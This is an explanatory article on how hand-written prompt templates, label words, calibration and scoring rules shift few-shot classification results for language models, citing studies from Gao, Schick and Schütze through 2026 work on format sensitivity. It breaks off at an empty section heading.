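# Choosing among hand-written prompts in few-shot evaluation: how templates and label words change reported results

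## How does a prompt turn a language model into a classifier, and why does wording matter?

Few-shot evaluation measures how well a language model performs a task when only a handful of labelled examples are available. The task is usually text classification, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Given a text with a gap or an unfinished text, a language model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. To turn these probabilities into a class, a researcher places fixed text around the input, with a slot where an answer would naturally go, and chooses which word in the slot will stand for each class. The fixed text with its slot is the *template*. The mapping from classes to words is the *verbaliser*, and the chosen words are the *label words*. A template and a verbaliser together make a *prompt*, and a prompt written by a person rather than found by a search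 procedure is a *manual prompt*.

For most tasks, a person can write many prompts that look equally sensible, but their scores can differ by many points on the same model and data. Wording matters because word probabilities determine the predicted class, and those probabilities depend on much besides the content of the text being classified. Evaluators therefore have to choose a prompt, usually with very few labelled examples, and their choice affects comparisons with other models and with methods that find prompts automatically.

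### One film review, from text to class

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, use the example review "A three-hour cinema master class." It can be classified with a prompt that Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) used for film reviews in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*. The template is "[review] It was ___." and the label words are *great* for the positive class and *terrible* for the negative one. Given the filled template, "A three-hour cinema master class. It was ___.", the model returns a probability for every word that could fill the blank. If *great* gets 0.06 and *terrible* gets 0.02 (invented numbers), the predicted class is positive because *great* has the higher probability. The procedure ignores the remaining 0.92, which is spread over *long*, *superb*, *a*, *directed* and thousands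 of other words.

Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, gave the general rule. Write T(x) for the input x placed in the template, v(c) for the label word of class c, and s(w | T(x)) for the raw score that the model gives word w in the slot. Then

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\, s(v(c) \mid T(x))}{\sum_{c'} \exp\, s(v(c') \mid T(x))}$$

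where the sum runs over the classes only, not over the whole vocabulary. The predicted class is the one with the highest p(c | x). Word probabilities come from the same raw scores, divided by a much larger sum that is the same for every label word, so that sum cancels and one can start from the probabilities directly. In the example p(positive | x) is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75. The original 0.06 has disappeared from view, and 0.0006 against 0.0002 would have given the same 0.75.

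A masked language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, is trained to fill gaps anywhere in a text, so the slot can sit in the middle of the template. GPT-type models predict only what comes next, so the slot has to come last. Vocabulary entries, called tokens, are often pieces of words. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, found tokenizers that split *toxic* into "to" and "xic". The probability of such a word is a product with one factor per token, and each factor is at most one, so longer labels tend to score lower because of their length alone. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a separate bias that earlier corrections had overlooked. A common remedy is to divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters.

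Chat models usually write out an answer, which a script then searches for the label. Scoring by probability is still used, especially for base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet tuned to follow instructions. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of it. The "cloze" formulation follows the procedure above but puts a whole answer text in the slot. In the multiple-choice formulation, the template lists the possible answers with letters, and A, B, C and D become the label words.

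### Two uses for a handful of labelled examples

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) added solved examples to the input in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. Each *demonstration* is a labelled example in the same template with its label word filled in, and the new review comes last with an empty slot: "Subpar acting. It was terrible. Beautiful film. It was great. A three-hour cinema master class. It was ___." In this method, called *in-context learning*, the model's weights don't change. The demonstrations affect the next-word probabilities only by being part of the input text. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as the input length allowed.

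*Prompt-based fine-tuning* changes the weights instead. Each labelled example goes through the template, the formula above gives a probability for its correct class, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise that probability. This reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. For the review above, the loss is about 0.29 with a probability of 0.75 on the correct class, and would be about 0.05 at 0.95. Ordinary fine-tuning is similar but attaches a new output layer with random starting values. For a two-class task on RoBERTa-large, Gao and colleagues count 2,048 new parameters in that layer, which is a lot to learn from 32 examples. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no parameters, because *great* and *terrible* already have output weights from pre-training.

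Labelled data serve three purposes. The *training set* supplies the demonstrations or the examples for fine-tuning. The *validation set* (some papers say development set) is used to choose the number of demonstrations, the length of training, the prompt and other options. The *test set* gives the final score and should play no part in these choices, because a researcher who picks the prompt with the best test score is using the test set as a validation set. Gao and colleagues used 16 training examples per class and a validation set of the same size, arguing that a larger one would give a significant advantage and defeat the purpose of learning from little data. Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, point out that a "16-shot" result of this kind relies on 32 labelled examples per class. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) uses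 the term *true few-shot* for the stricter setting in which every decision, including the choice of prompt, relies only on the few given examples.

Researchers may even choose the scoring rule based on validation results. Brown and colleagues compared answers by probability per token on most multiple-choice tasks, but on three datasets they used a different rule, discussed below, because it did better on the development set.

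### How wording enters the score

Some label words are more likely than others even before the model sees a review. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed this by putting the string "N/A" where the review should be. After the demonstrations "Subpar acting" (negative) and "Beautiful film" (positive), GPT-3 should have split its probability evenly between the two classes, but it put 61.8% on *Positive*. The paper traced this tilt, the *label-word prior*, to several causes. The model favours words that are common in its pre-training text. On a balanced set of encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist", and the frequency of a class name on the web correlated moderately (r = 0.67) with how often the model predicted it. Demonstrations also tilt predictions towards the label that occurs most often and the one that occurs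 last. After three positive demonstrations and then a single negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 predicted negative nearly nine times out of ten.

Larger and newer models still show the prior, though word frequency explains it less well. Guo and Yuan tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, among them Llama-3 and Qwen3.5, on 20 pairs of label words. They looked for label collapse, where the model gives the same label whatever the input. With *circle* and *square* as label words, and demonstrations that used both about equally often, more than four-fifths of the answers were "circle" in 170 of 172 conditions. They then compared the probabilities of the two words when the input was only "Answer:", with no demonstrations or query. In 28 of 37 collapsed cases, the more probable word on this input was also the one the model collapsed to. Frequency in ordinary text predicted the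 direction in only 7 of the 14 cases where the two words differed clearly in frequency, no better than chance. Fourteen cases are few, but the safer reading is that the prior depends on the particular model and has to be measured there rather than inferred from word counts.

Label bias also affects models that grade other models' answers with *Yes* or *No*. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), the model was already biased towards *Yes*. Demonstrations skewed towards acceptance added to that bias and sharply increased approvals, while an equal skew towards rejection had little effect.

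Another problem is that one meaning has many wordings and the verbaliser counts only the listed ones. Suppose that after a glowing review the model favours *superb*, *magnificent* and *wonderful*. All three express the positive class, but they take probability away from *great*, the listed word. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect. In its example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". "Bathtub" is not an option, but it takes probability that would otherwise have gone to the right answer. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives a toy case. Asked "Who barks?", a model gives *dog* 0.3, *puppy* 0.3 and *cat* 0.4. If the options are *dog* and *cat*, the model picks *cat*, although it gave words for dogs a total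 probability of 0.6.

Different written forms of the same word also compete for probability. *Great*, *great* and *great* with a space before it can be three separate vocabulary entries, each with its own probability, which is why *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) recommends consistent formatting and a leading space that matches natural text. The verbaliser can also map each class to a set of words and add up their probabilities, although Gao and colleagues found no significant gains from mapping classes to sets, at least after fine-tuning.

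Then there is the end of the template. The last few words before the slot largely determine what kind of word can follow, and with it which label words are usable at all. Zhao and colleagues wrote a series of templates for the same film reviews, and the label words had to change with the endings:

| End of the template | Label word, positive | Label word, negative |
|---|---|---|
| "The critics agreed that this movie was" | good | bad |
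| "Positive Review?" | Yes | No |
| "Stars:" | 5 | 0 |
| "I" | liked | hated |

After "Stars:", a digit is likely and *good* is unlikely. After "I", a verb is likely, but *liked* shares the probability with *watched*, *saw* and *think*, which don't indicate the class. *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2020) says that, ideally, a label word should suit the slot if and only if its class is the correct one. "It was ___" comes close to this with *great* and *terrible*, but fails badly with *long* and *short*, which fit the slot naturally but don't indicate the class, since a long film may be good or bad. The template and verbaliser therefore have to suit each other, and a low score for a prompt does not show which of the two was at fault.

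### Calibration and channel scoring

A fixed tilt in the label words can be measured and removed. Keep the review and the template, but let the label words be *good* and *bad*, and suppose the following numbers, which are again invented:

| | good | bad |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the review | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Probability after an empty input | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| First row divided by second | 1.5 | 0.8 |

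The plain rule classifies the review as negative, which is wrong, because *bad* has a probability of 0.040 and *good* has 0.030. But *bad* was already more likely in this slot without the review, at 0.05 to 0.02 for *good*. The review raised the probability of *good* by half and lowered that of *bad* by a fifth. Dividing each word's probability with the review by its probability without it corrects for the initial difference. The result is 1.5 for *good* and 0.8 for *bad*, so the review is classified as positive.

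Zhao and colleagues call this *contextual calibration*. They keep the whole prompt, including the demonstrations, and replace only the test input with a content-free one. They average the label probabilities over three such inputs ("N/A", the mask token and the empty string) to get reference probabilities. They then divide each label's probability on the real input by its reference probability and predict the label with the largest quotient. The method needs no labelled data because it assumes that a content-free input should make all classes equally likely. With two classes, the division moves the decision threshold. The plain rule predicts positive when p(good)/p(bad) exceeds 1, and the calibrated rule does so when the ratio exceeds 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. The ratio in the example is 0.75, so the plain rule predicts negative and the calibrated rule predicts positive.

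Brown and colleagues had already used a similar method on those three datasets in 2020, dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer: " or "A: ". Holtzman and colleagues made this a general rule, using the end of the template as the reference. For a question ending in "because", they divide by the answer's probability after "because" alone. They intended this to correct for competition between wordings, and it works when each label word receives a fixed share of the probability that goes to its meaning. If *great* always receives a fifth of the probability of the positive meaning, that fifth appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. If the share depends on the input, because a review in a grand style shifts probability from *great* to *magnificent*, it does not cancel and part of the problem remains.

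The empty input can also be a biased reference point. When the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, a researcher would replace both with "N/A". *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that this tilts the model towards "entailment", the label for a sentence that does contain the answer, presumably because the two strings match. In Guo and Yuan's 2026 experiments, contextual calibration repaired only 16 of 45 collapsed conditions. Subtracting the average log-odds over the whole batch of test inputs restored balance in all 45, so the tilt was a single shared offset, and the empty input had often given a poor estimate of its size. However, the batch method needs all the test inputs together, and it pushes predictions towards an even split, which is right only if the classes are about equally common.

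Min and colleagues' *channel* method puts the label first and scores the input instead of the label word. It compares the probability of "A three-hour cinema master class." after "It was great." with its probability after "It was terrible." The scored text is the same in both cases, so a label has no advantage from being a more common or shorter word. The label's wording still matters because the probability of the review depends on the text before it.

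In an example from Holtzman and colleagues' paper, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 after "The bar closed because", and gave the nearly synonymous "it was 3:30AM" about −20. When each reason came first and the model scored the statement that the bar closed, both log-probabilities were about −12.

### What fine-tuning repairs

Calibration and channel scoring do not change the model's weights. Prompt-based fine-tuning does, which can correct for some of the same effects, and the formula gives a fair idea of which ones. A constant bias towards one label word is easy to correct because every training example provides evidence of it and a small shift in the scores removes it. Competition from unlisted words also mostly stops mattering. The loss compares label words only with each other, so *superb* may keep its probability as long as *great* outscores *terrible* on favourable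 reviews.

The template also becomes much less important. Logan and colleagues removed it, leaving only the input and a slot, and found these "null prompts" competitive with manual ones on many tasks after fine-tuning. They still had to choose only the order of the parts. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, instead filled the template with irrelevant text. They tested whether models could decide if one sentence follows from another, and one template placed a remark about overboiled bonito flakes between the two sentences. Models learned as fast with such text as with a proper instruction. Null templates did much worse on average in these experiments, but those with the slot between the two sentences nearly caught up after 32 examples, which is consistent with Logan and colleagues' results on the importance of order.

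The effect of label words is much harder to train away. When Webson and Pavlick replaced *yes* and *no* with *cat* and *dog*, or swapped *yes* and *no*, models learned much more slowly. Sensible substitutes such as *agree* and *disagree* also lagged behind *yes* and *no* until there were 256 training examples. Gao and colleagues found that swapping *great* and *terrible* on film reviews still hurt performance after fine-tuning on 16 examples per class. A likely reason is that fine-tuning can correct a bias toward one label by adjusting one number, but when the labels are swapped, every training example conflicts with associations the model learned from billions of words in pre-training. All three studies are from 2020 and 2021, and most of their fine-tuning was on models with a few hundred million to a few billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

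## How far does the score move when only the prompt changes?

Gao and colleagues ran a pilot study on two datasets before settling on prompts for their main experiments. SST-2 contains positive and negative sentences from film reviews. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 16 examples per class, varied the prompt, and repeated each run on five random draws of training and validation data. In the table, S, S1 and S2 stand for the sentences, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation across the five draws.

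| Dataset | Template | Label words | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | S It was ___. | great / terrible | 92.7 ± 0.9 |
| SST-2 | S It was ___. | good / bad | 92.5 ± 1.0 |
| SST-2 | S It was ___. | cat / dog | 91.5 ± 1.4 |
| SST-2 | S It was ___. | dog / cat | 86.2 ± 5.4 |
| SST-2 | S It was ___. | terrible / great | 83.2 ± 6.9 |
| SST-2 | ordinary fine-tuning | none | 81.4 ± 3.8 |
| SNLI | S1? ___, S2 | Yes / Maybe / No | 77.2 ± 3.7 |
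| SNLI | S1. ___, S2 | Yes / Maybe / No | 76.2 ± 3.3 |
| SNLI | S1? ___ S2 | Yes / Maybe / No | 74.9 ± 3.0 |
| SNLI | S1 S2 ___ | Yes / Maybe / No | 65.8 ± 2.4 |
| SNLI | S2? ___, S1 | Yes / Maybe / No | 62.9 ± 4.1 |
| SNLI | S1? ___, S2 | Maybe / No / Yes | 60.6 ± 4.8 |
| SNLI | ordinary fine-tuning | none | 48.4 ± 4.8 |

The label words stand in the order positive / negative for SST-2 and entailment / neutral / contradiction for SNLI.

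All five SST-2 prompts share one template, so the label words alone account for the differences. *Great/terrible* and *good/bad* are 0.2 points apart, with a standard deviation of about 1, so this evidence doesn't show that either is better. *Cat/dog*, with *cat* as the positive label, scores only 1.2 points below *great/terrible*, so 32 examples were enough for the model to learn an arbitrary pair of labels. The score drops by 6.5 points when *dog* is the positive label instead, and by 9.5 points when *great* and *terrible* are swapped.

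The first five SNLI prompts use the same label words with different templates. Replacing the question mark with a full stop lowers the score by 1 point and leaving out the comma lowers it by 2.3, both less than the deviation of 3 to 4 points between draws. Moving the slot to the end lowers it by 11.4 points, and putting the second sentence first lowers it by 14.3. The last SNLI prompt uses the best template but rotates the label words so that every class gets a wrong one, and it scores 16.6 points below the best prompt.

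The choice of template and the choice of label words can each lower the score by more than ten points, but the effect of small variations on a sensible prompt is mostly within the noise between draws. The position of the slot is an exception. Nobody would choose *terrible* as the label word for a good film, but putting the slot at the end is a natural choice, and the only one for GPT-type models.

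Poor label words also made the results less repeatable. On SST-2, the standard deviation rose from 0.9 points with *great/terrible* to 6.9 when the two words were swapped, so the score depended heavily on which 32 examples the model trained on. The worst SNLI prompt still beat ordinary fine-tuning by 12 points, but the worst SST-2 prompt beat it by only 1.8, well within the variation between runs.

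### Prompts that all looked reasonable

Some of the prompts in that pilot were bad on purpose. Schick and Schütze wrote four or six prompts per dataset that all made intuitive sense, and fine-tuned a separate copy of RoBERTa-large with each one on ten labelled examples. (This is the first step of their method, pattern-exploiting training or PET, which afterwards combines the copies.) Their figures for the worst and the best single prompt are therefore closer to what a careful researcher risks:

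| Dataset | Task | Classes | Prompts | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | stars given to a restaurant | 5 | 4 | 39.6 | 52.4 | 12.8 |
| AG's News | topic of a news story | 4 | 6 | 82.1 | 85.0 | 2.9 |
| Yahoo Questions | topic of a question | 10 | 6 | 50.2 | 63.6 | 13.4 |
| MNLI | entailment, as in SNLI | 3 | 4 | 36.4 | 40.2 | 3.8 |

The four Yelp prompts use the same label words, from *terrible* to *great*. They differ only in whether the review follows "It was ___." or "Just ___!", or comes before "All in all, it was ___." or "In summary, the restaurant is ___." All four are good English, yet their scores differed by up to almost 13 points. The small gap on MNLI is only weak evidence that the prompt matters less there. Guessing among three classes gives 33%, so none of the four models had learned much, and there was little room for their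 scores to differ.

Accuracy differed more between prompts before any training. Schick and Schütze report that its standard deviation across prompts was then 9.6 points on Yelp, 7.2 on AG's News, 9.1 on Yahoo and 4.3 on MNLI. A standard deviation can't be much more than half the distance between the highest and lowest value, so the gap between the best and worst prompts must have been at least 16 points on Yelp and Yahoo, 13 on AG's News and 7 on MNLI. Training on ten examples narrowed the gap on all four datasets and nearly closed it on AG's News.

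### In-context learning

In-context learning has no training step that could compensate for a weak prompt. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) measured how the choice of template affects results on 21 models with up to 70 billion parameters and four datasets: SST-2, AG News, DBPedia (encyclopaedia entries) and TREC (types of question). Each template had four parts: an introduction to the input ("input:", "text:", "sentence:" or nothing), the text around the label word (such as "sentiment: ___" or "All in all ___."), a separator between the input and its label, and a separator between demonstrations. SST-2 had 216 templates, made from four introductions, nine texts around the label word and six combinations of separators. The other datasets had 168 each. The label words stayed the same.

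Across 30 runs, with ten randomly drawn templates for each of three random sets of demonstrations, the standard deviation reached 35% of the mean score even for the largest models. Some of that variation comes from the demonstrations, since they changed too. On SST-2 with two demonstrations, the Falcon models' average score rose with size, from 65% at 1 billion parameters to 77% at 7 billion and 79% at 40 billion, but the standard deviation barely changed, at 17, 16 and 17 points. On DBPedia with four demonstrations, the standard deviation fell as the models grew, from 23 to 18 to 6 points.

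With an average of 79%, a deviation of 17 points and a maximum of 100%, the scores probably have a long lower tail from templates that do very badly. Voronov and colleagues found that a poor template could reduce even the strongest models to guessing. They also ranked 30 templates in each setting, and on average the tenth best reached 90% of the best one's score.

No separator or phrase tested was consistently poor, and parts that did badly elsewhere sometimes combined into the best template of all. A rule of thumb about wording is therefore unlikely to replace testing whole templates.

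The deviation depended partly on the scoring rule. For the three Falcon models on SST-2, it fell to 9 or 10 points with channel scoring. Contextual calibration raised the average but left the deviation between 13 and 17 points, presumably because a template can hurt performance in ways other than biasing the model toward certain label words.

### Formats that mean the same

Templates such as "sentiment: ___" and "All in all ___." differ in wording, so one might expect their scores to differ somewhat. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) allowed only changes that no human reader would care about. They wrote a small grammar of prompt formats that keeps the field names, such as "Passage" and "Answer", but varies their letter case, the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields, and the numbering style of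 option lists. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" may become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …". They kept the demonstrations and their order fixed.

One study measured the *spread*, the accuracy of the best prompt format minus that of the worst, with model and data held fixed. It tested LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B's instruction-tuned version on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten randomly drawn formats for each task. The median spread was 7.5 points. For a fifth of the tasks, it was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The largest spread was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B.

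For GPT-3.5, which they could access only through a paid interface, they searched 320 formats per task. Scoring every format on every example would have been expensive, so they used a bandit algorithm, which scores formats on small batches and gives more batches to those that look promising. They spent half the budget on finding the best format and half on finding the worst. The median spread between the best and worst formats was 6.4 points, and the largest was 56. The search cost less than 10 dollars per task on average.

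The spread in scores across prompts persisted despite each of the usual remedies: increasing model size to 70 billion parameters, instruction tuning, and using five demonstrations instead of one.

Spreads from different studies are hard to compare because a spread can only grow as formats are added. A standard deviation doesn't tend to grow this way. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected spread is about 3.1 standard deviations for ten formats and about 4.5 for 48. By that conversion, Sclar and colleagues' median spread of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of between 2 and 3 points, far below the 16 or 17 that Voronov and colleagues measured for Falcon on SST-2. Changes of wording and demonstrations probably explain much of the difference, though the tasks also differed.

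### Larger and newer models

Formatting matters much less to the largest chat models. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, reused most of this set-up, with 52 tasks, ten formats for each and two fixed demonstrations. They ran two large models on ten of the tasks and set them beside two small open ones:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over formats (points) | Spread (points) |
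|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 5.8 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

GPT-4.1 was barely more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on these tasks, but its spread across prompts was a sixth as large. So the smaller spread was not due to scores being too close to 100% to vary much.

Part of the remaining 3.2 points is probably chance. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 62% has a standard error of 1.5 points. Ten equally good formats, each scored on its own sample of that size, would show a spread of almost 5 points. Using the same examples for every format removes much, but not all, of this noise. But an average over ten tasks can hide large spreads on individual tasks, which still reached 8 to 10 points for both large models.

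Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images also changes with the prompt format. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), GPT-5.2-nano's accuracy ranged from 57.2% to 61.4% across 48 prompt formats, and GPT-5.2-mini's from 67.6% to 71.8%. Each range is 4.2 points, which over 48 formats suggests a standard deviation of about 1 point, the same as GPT-4.1's. Among the open models in that study, Qwen2.5-VL had an accuracy deviation of 7.1 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.6 at 32 billion.

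Among models below about 8 billion parameters, size is a poor guide to how far the score moves with the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters on five benchmarks, with 500 examples each. It measured each model's spread in score over four prompts: a plain one, one with the instruction moved, one with three demonstrations, and one with no explicit instruction. The rank correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the benchmarks, and none of the five correlations was statistically significant. On SST-2, the spread was 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) and 50 points for Mistral-7B. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had the wider spread on SST-2.

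Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, came to a different conclusion about size, using 50 open models and a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy. They took multiple-choice questions and five templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. For each question they masked every possible subset of the words in the question and its options, and recorded v, the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer. The *interaction* of a group of words is the part of v that appears only when all of them are present. For two words a and b it is

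$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

where v(∅) is the score with every word masked. Larger groups follow the same pattern of alternating signs. In one example the question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Capitalising "Answers" in the template changed the model's choice from the right option to a wrong one. The interaction of *lay* and *eggs* hardly moved, from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of *NOT*, *lay*, *eggs* and *dogs* went from 0.52 to −0.06.

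The sensitivity score measures how much the strong interactions change, in relative terms, from one template to another, averaged over pairs of templates. It runs from 0, if nothing changes, to 2, if they all reverse sign. The 50 models scored between 1.27 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and 1.75 (Mistral-7B-v0.3), so even the steadiest model is quite unsteady by this measure. Even when the final answer stayed the same, 60 to 80% of the strong interactions reversed sign or changed by more than a factor of two. Models with lower scores tended to give the same answer under different templates more often. But the score can't be converted into points of accuracy, and a model whose interactions shift a good deal may still answer correctly every time.

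Within a model family, larger models had lower sensitivity scores. Almost every instruction-tuned model had a lower sensitivity score than its base version, and dense models had lower scores than mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parameters. Adding demonstrations also lowered the score, mostly when going from none to one. This helps explain why Sclar and colleagues, who compared one demonstration with five, saw little benefit from the extra ones.

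Qin and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, with templates that differed only in small details. Karmakar and Chatterjee stopped at 7.6 billion and made larger changes to the prompt. Both results can hold, and together with the figures for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 they suggest that larger models give steadier scores mainly when the changes are trivial formatting, and only when the models compared span a wide range of sizes.

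Instruction tuning also reduces sensitivity to the prompt but does not eliminate it. Voronov and colleagues still found marked sensitivity in Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. For chat models, the template can even matter more than the demonstrations. Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* that a carefully written template made demonstrations unnecessary for some tasks and languages.

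Training models to handle format changes has had mixed results. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on data that presented the same content in several formats. Accuracy rose considerably, but the spread across formats shrank significantly for only one model. Batch calibration reduced the spread for six, though its performance dropped most when the researchers made one class 90% of the data. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on several templates narrowed the gap between the best and worst templates for every model, with most of the gain coming from the first few templates added.

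### Where the instruction goes

A plain choice about layout produced the largest recent differences. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared prompts that keep the instruction next to the input with a prompt that puts the instruction and the list of labels first and asks for the answer after the input. Accuracy fell for all five models in their main group on both SST-2 and AG News:

| Model | SST-2, instruction next to input (%) | SST-2, instruction moved (%) | AG News, instruction next to input (%) | AG News, instruction moved (%) |
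|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.2 | 62.0 | 74.7 | 27.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.1 | 86.0 | 81.8 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 92.3 | 48.8 | 78.7 | 33.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.4 | 43.4 | 73.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7 | 83.2 | 89.2 | 66.0 |

The losses range from 6 to 47 points. Both layouts are common, and researchers rarely report which one they used. On two benchmarks of harder questions, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, the same move changed accuracy by no more than about 6 points in either direction. On MNLI, it clearly lowered accuracy for only two of the five models. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that when the input is a single short sentence, separating the instruction from it makes it unclear whether the task is to classify the text or continue it, but they did not test this.

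Some of these scores are suspiciously low. Mistral-7B's 43.4% on a two-class task is worse than guessing, and a model that favoured one label would still get about half right. More likely, the scoring script rejected some answers because of their format. If so, the drop reflects the prompt and the script together, and is weak evidence of how well the model can tell a good review from a bad one.

### When the model writes its answer

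The way answers are scored can also add to the sensitivity. Seleznyov and colleagues scored the same models by the probabilities of the permitted answers and by whether a written answer exactly matched the correct one. For Gemma 2 9B, switching from probabilities to written answers raised the standard deviation across formats from 1.5 to 16 points and lowered average accuracy from 66% to 55%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation rose from 3 to 5.5 points. Scores from written answers varied more for all eight models. Sclar and colleagues had also found larger spreads when scoring written answers.

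A scoring script that doesn't suit the prompt can make accuracy seem to collapse, as happened to Karmakar and Chatterjee. One of their prompts for ARC-Challenge asked the model to think step by step, but their script counted an answer as correct only if the text, or its last line, began with the right letter. Average accuracy over the five models dropped from 79.6% to 14.2%, below the 25% that guessing would give. When they searched the same texts for phrases such as "the correct answer is B", accuracy came back to 75.5%. Asking the model to add one final letter to its own reasoning gave 80.8%. Because the drop came from the scoring, they left this prompt out of their spread figures.

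The largest spread in their study, 91.6 points on SST-2, probably has a similar cause. It came from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means it was trained to imitate the larger model's reasoning. Such models write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers cut off the output after 32 tokens.

### Reasoning models and the ceiling

Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, look very steady when they have room to finish. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. One simply asked for the answer. Another cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and a third demanded nothing but the letter. No model's accuracy differed significantly between prompts:

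| Model | Plain question (%) | Expert role and method (%) | Letter only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |

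The first four models in the table score so close to 100% that changing the prompt could hardly move their scores, which is known as the ceiling problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 0.8 points when the prompt prescribed a method, but its wrong answers rose by about half, from about 15 to 23. On the logical-reasoning questions alone, the difference between its prompts was statistically significant. With so few errors, it is hard to tell whether the prompt really did harm. A benchmark on which the model got 60% right might have settled the question.

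The two small distilled models are more informative because their scores had plenty of room to move in both directions, and they moved by 1.3 and 1.5 points, though these results are also noisier. Ku tested separately whether each pair of scores lay within 2 points of each other. The test confirmed this for every pair with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 but for none with the two small models. The evidence therefore rules out large effects for the small models but not small ones.

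The same study suggests that small test sets can exaggerate the differences between prompts. On a single exam of 77 questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts, a 17-point spread that was statistically significant by the usual test. On the 1,037 questions, the spread shrank to 1.5 points and the order of the prompts changed.

The thinking phase affected accuracy far more than the prompt's wording did. When Ku switched it off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy fell by up to 8 points. Instructing the models to answer with only a letter did not lower accuracy, presumably because they had already reasoned in a separate phase.

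Prompt wording also matters when it determines whether a model reasons before answering. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) covers 29 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one condition the prompt asked for only the answer, and in another the model had to give it immediately. Models did better when merely asked, and the title suggests this is because some of them reason first anyway. Their average advantage was 8.0, 17.8, 6.8 and 12.9 points under four wordings of the request. Rewording the phrase that invites step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to how the models compared.

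## How do researchers choose among hand-written prompts?

When sensible prompts score ten points apart, the result a paper reports depends on whether and how its researchers chose one. Their procedures differ mainly in how many labelled examples they use, and the reported number of "shots" often leaves out most of those examples.

### Intuition and inheritance

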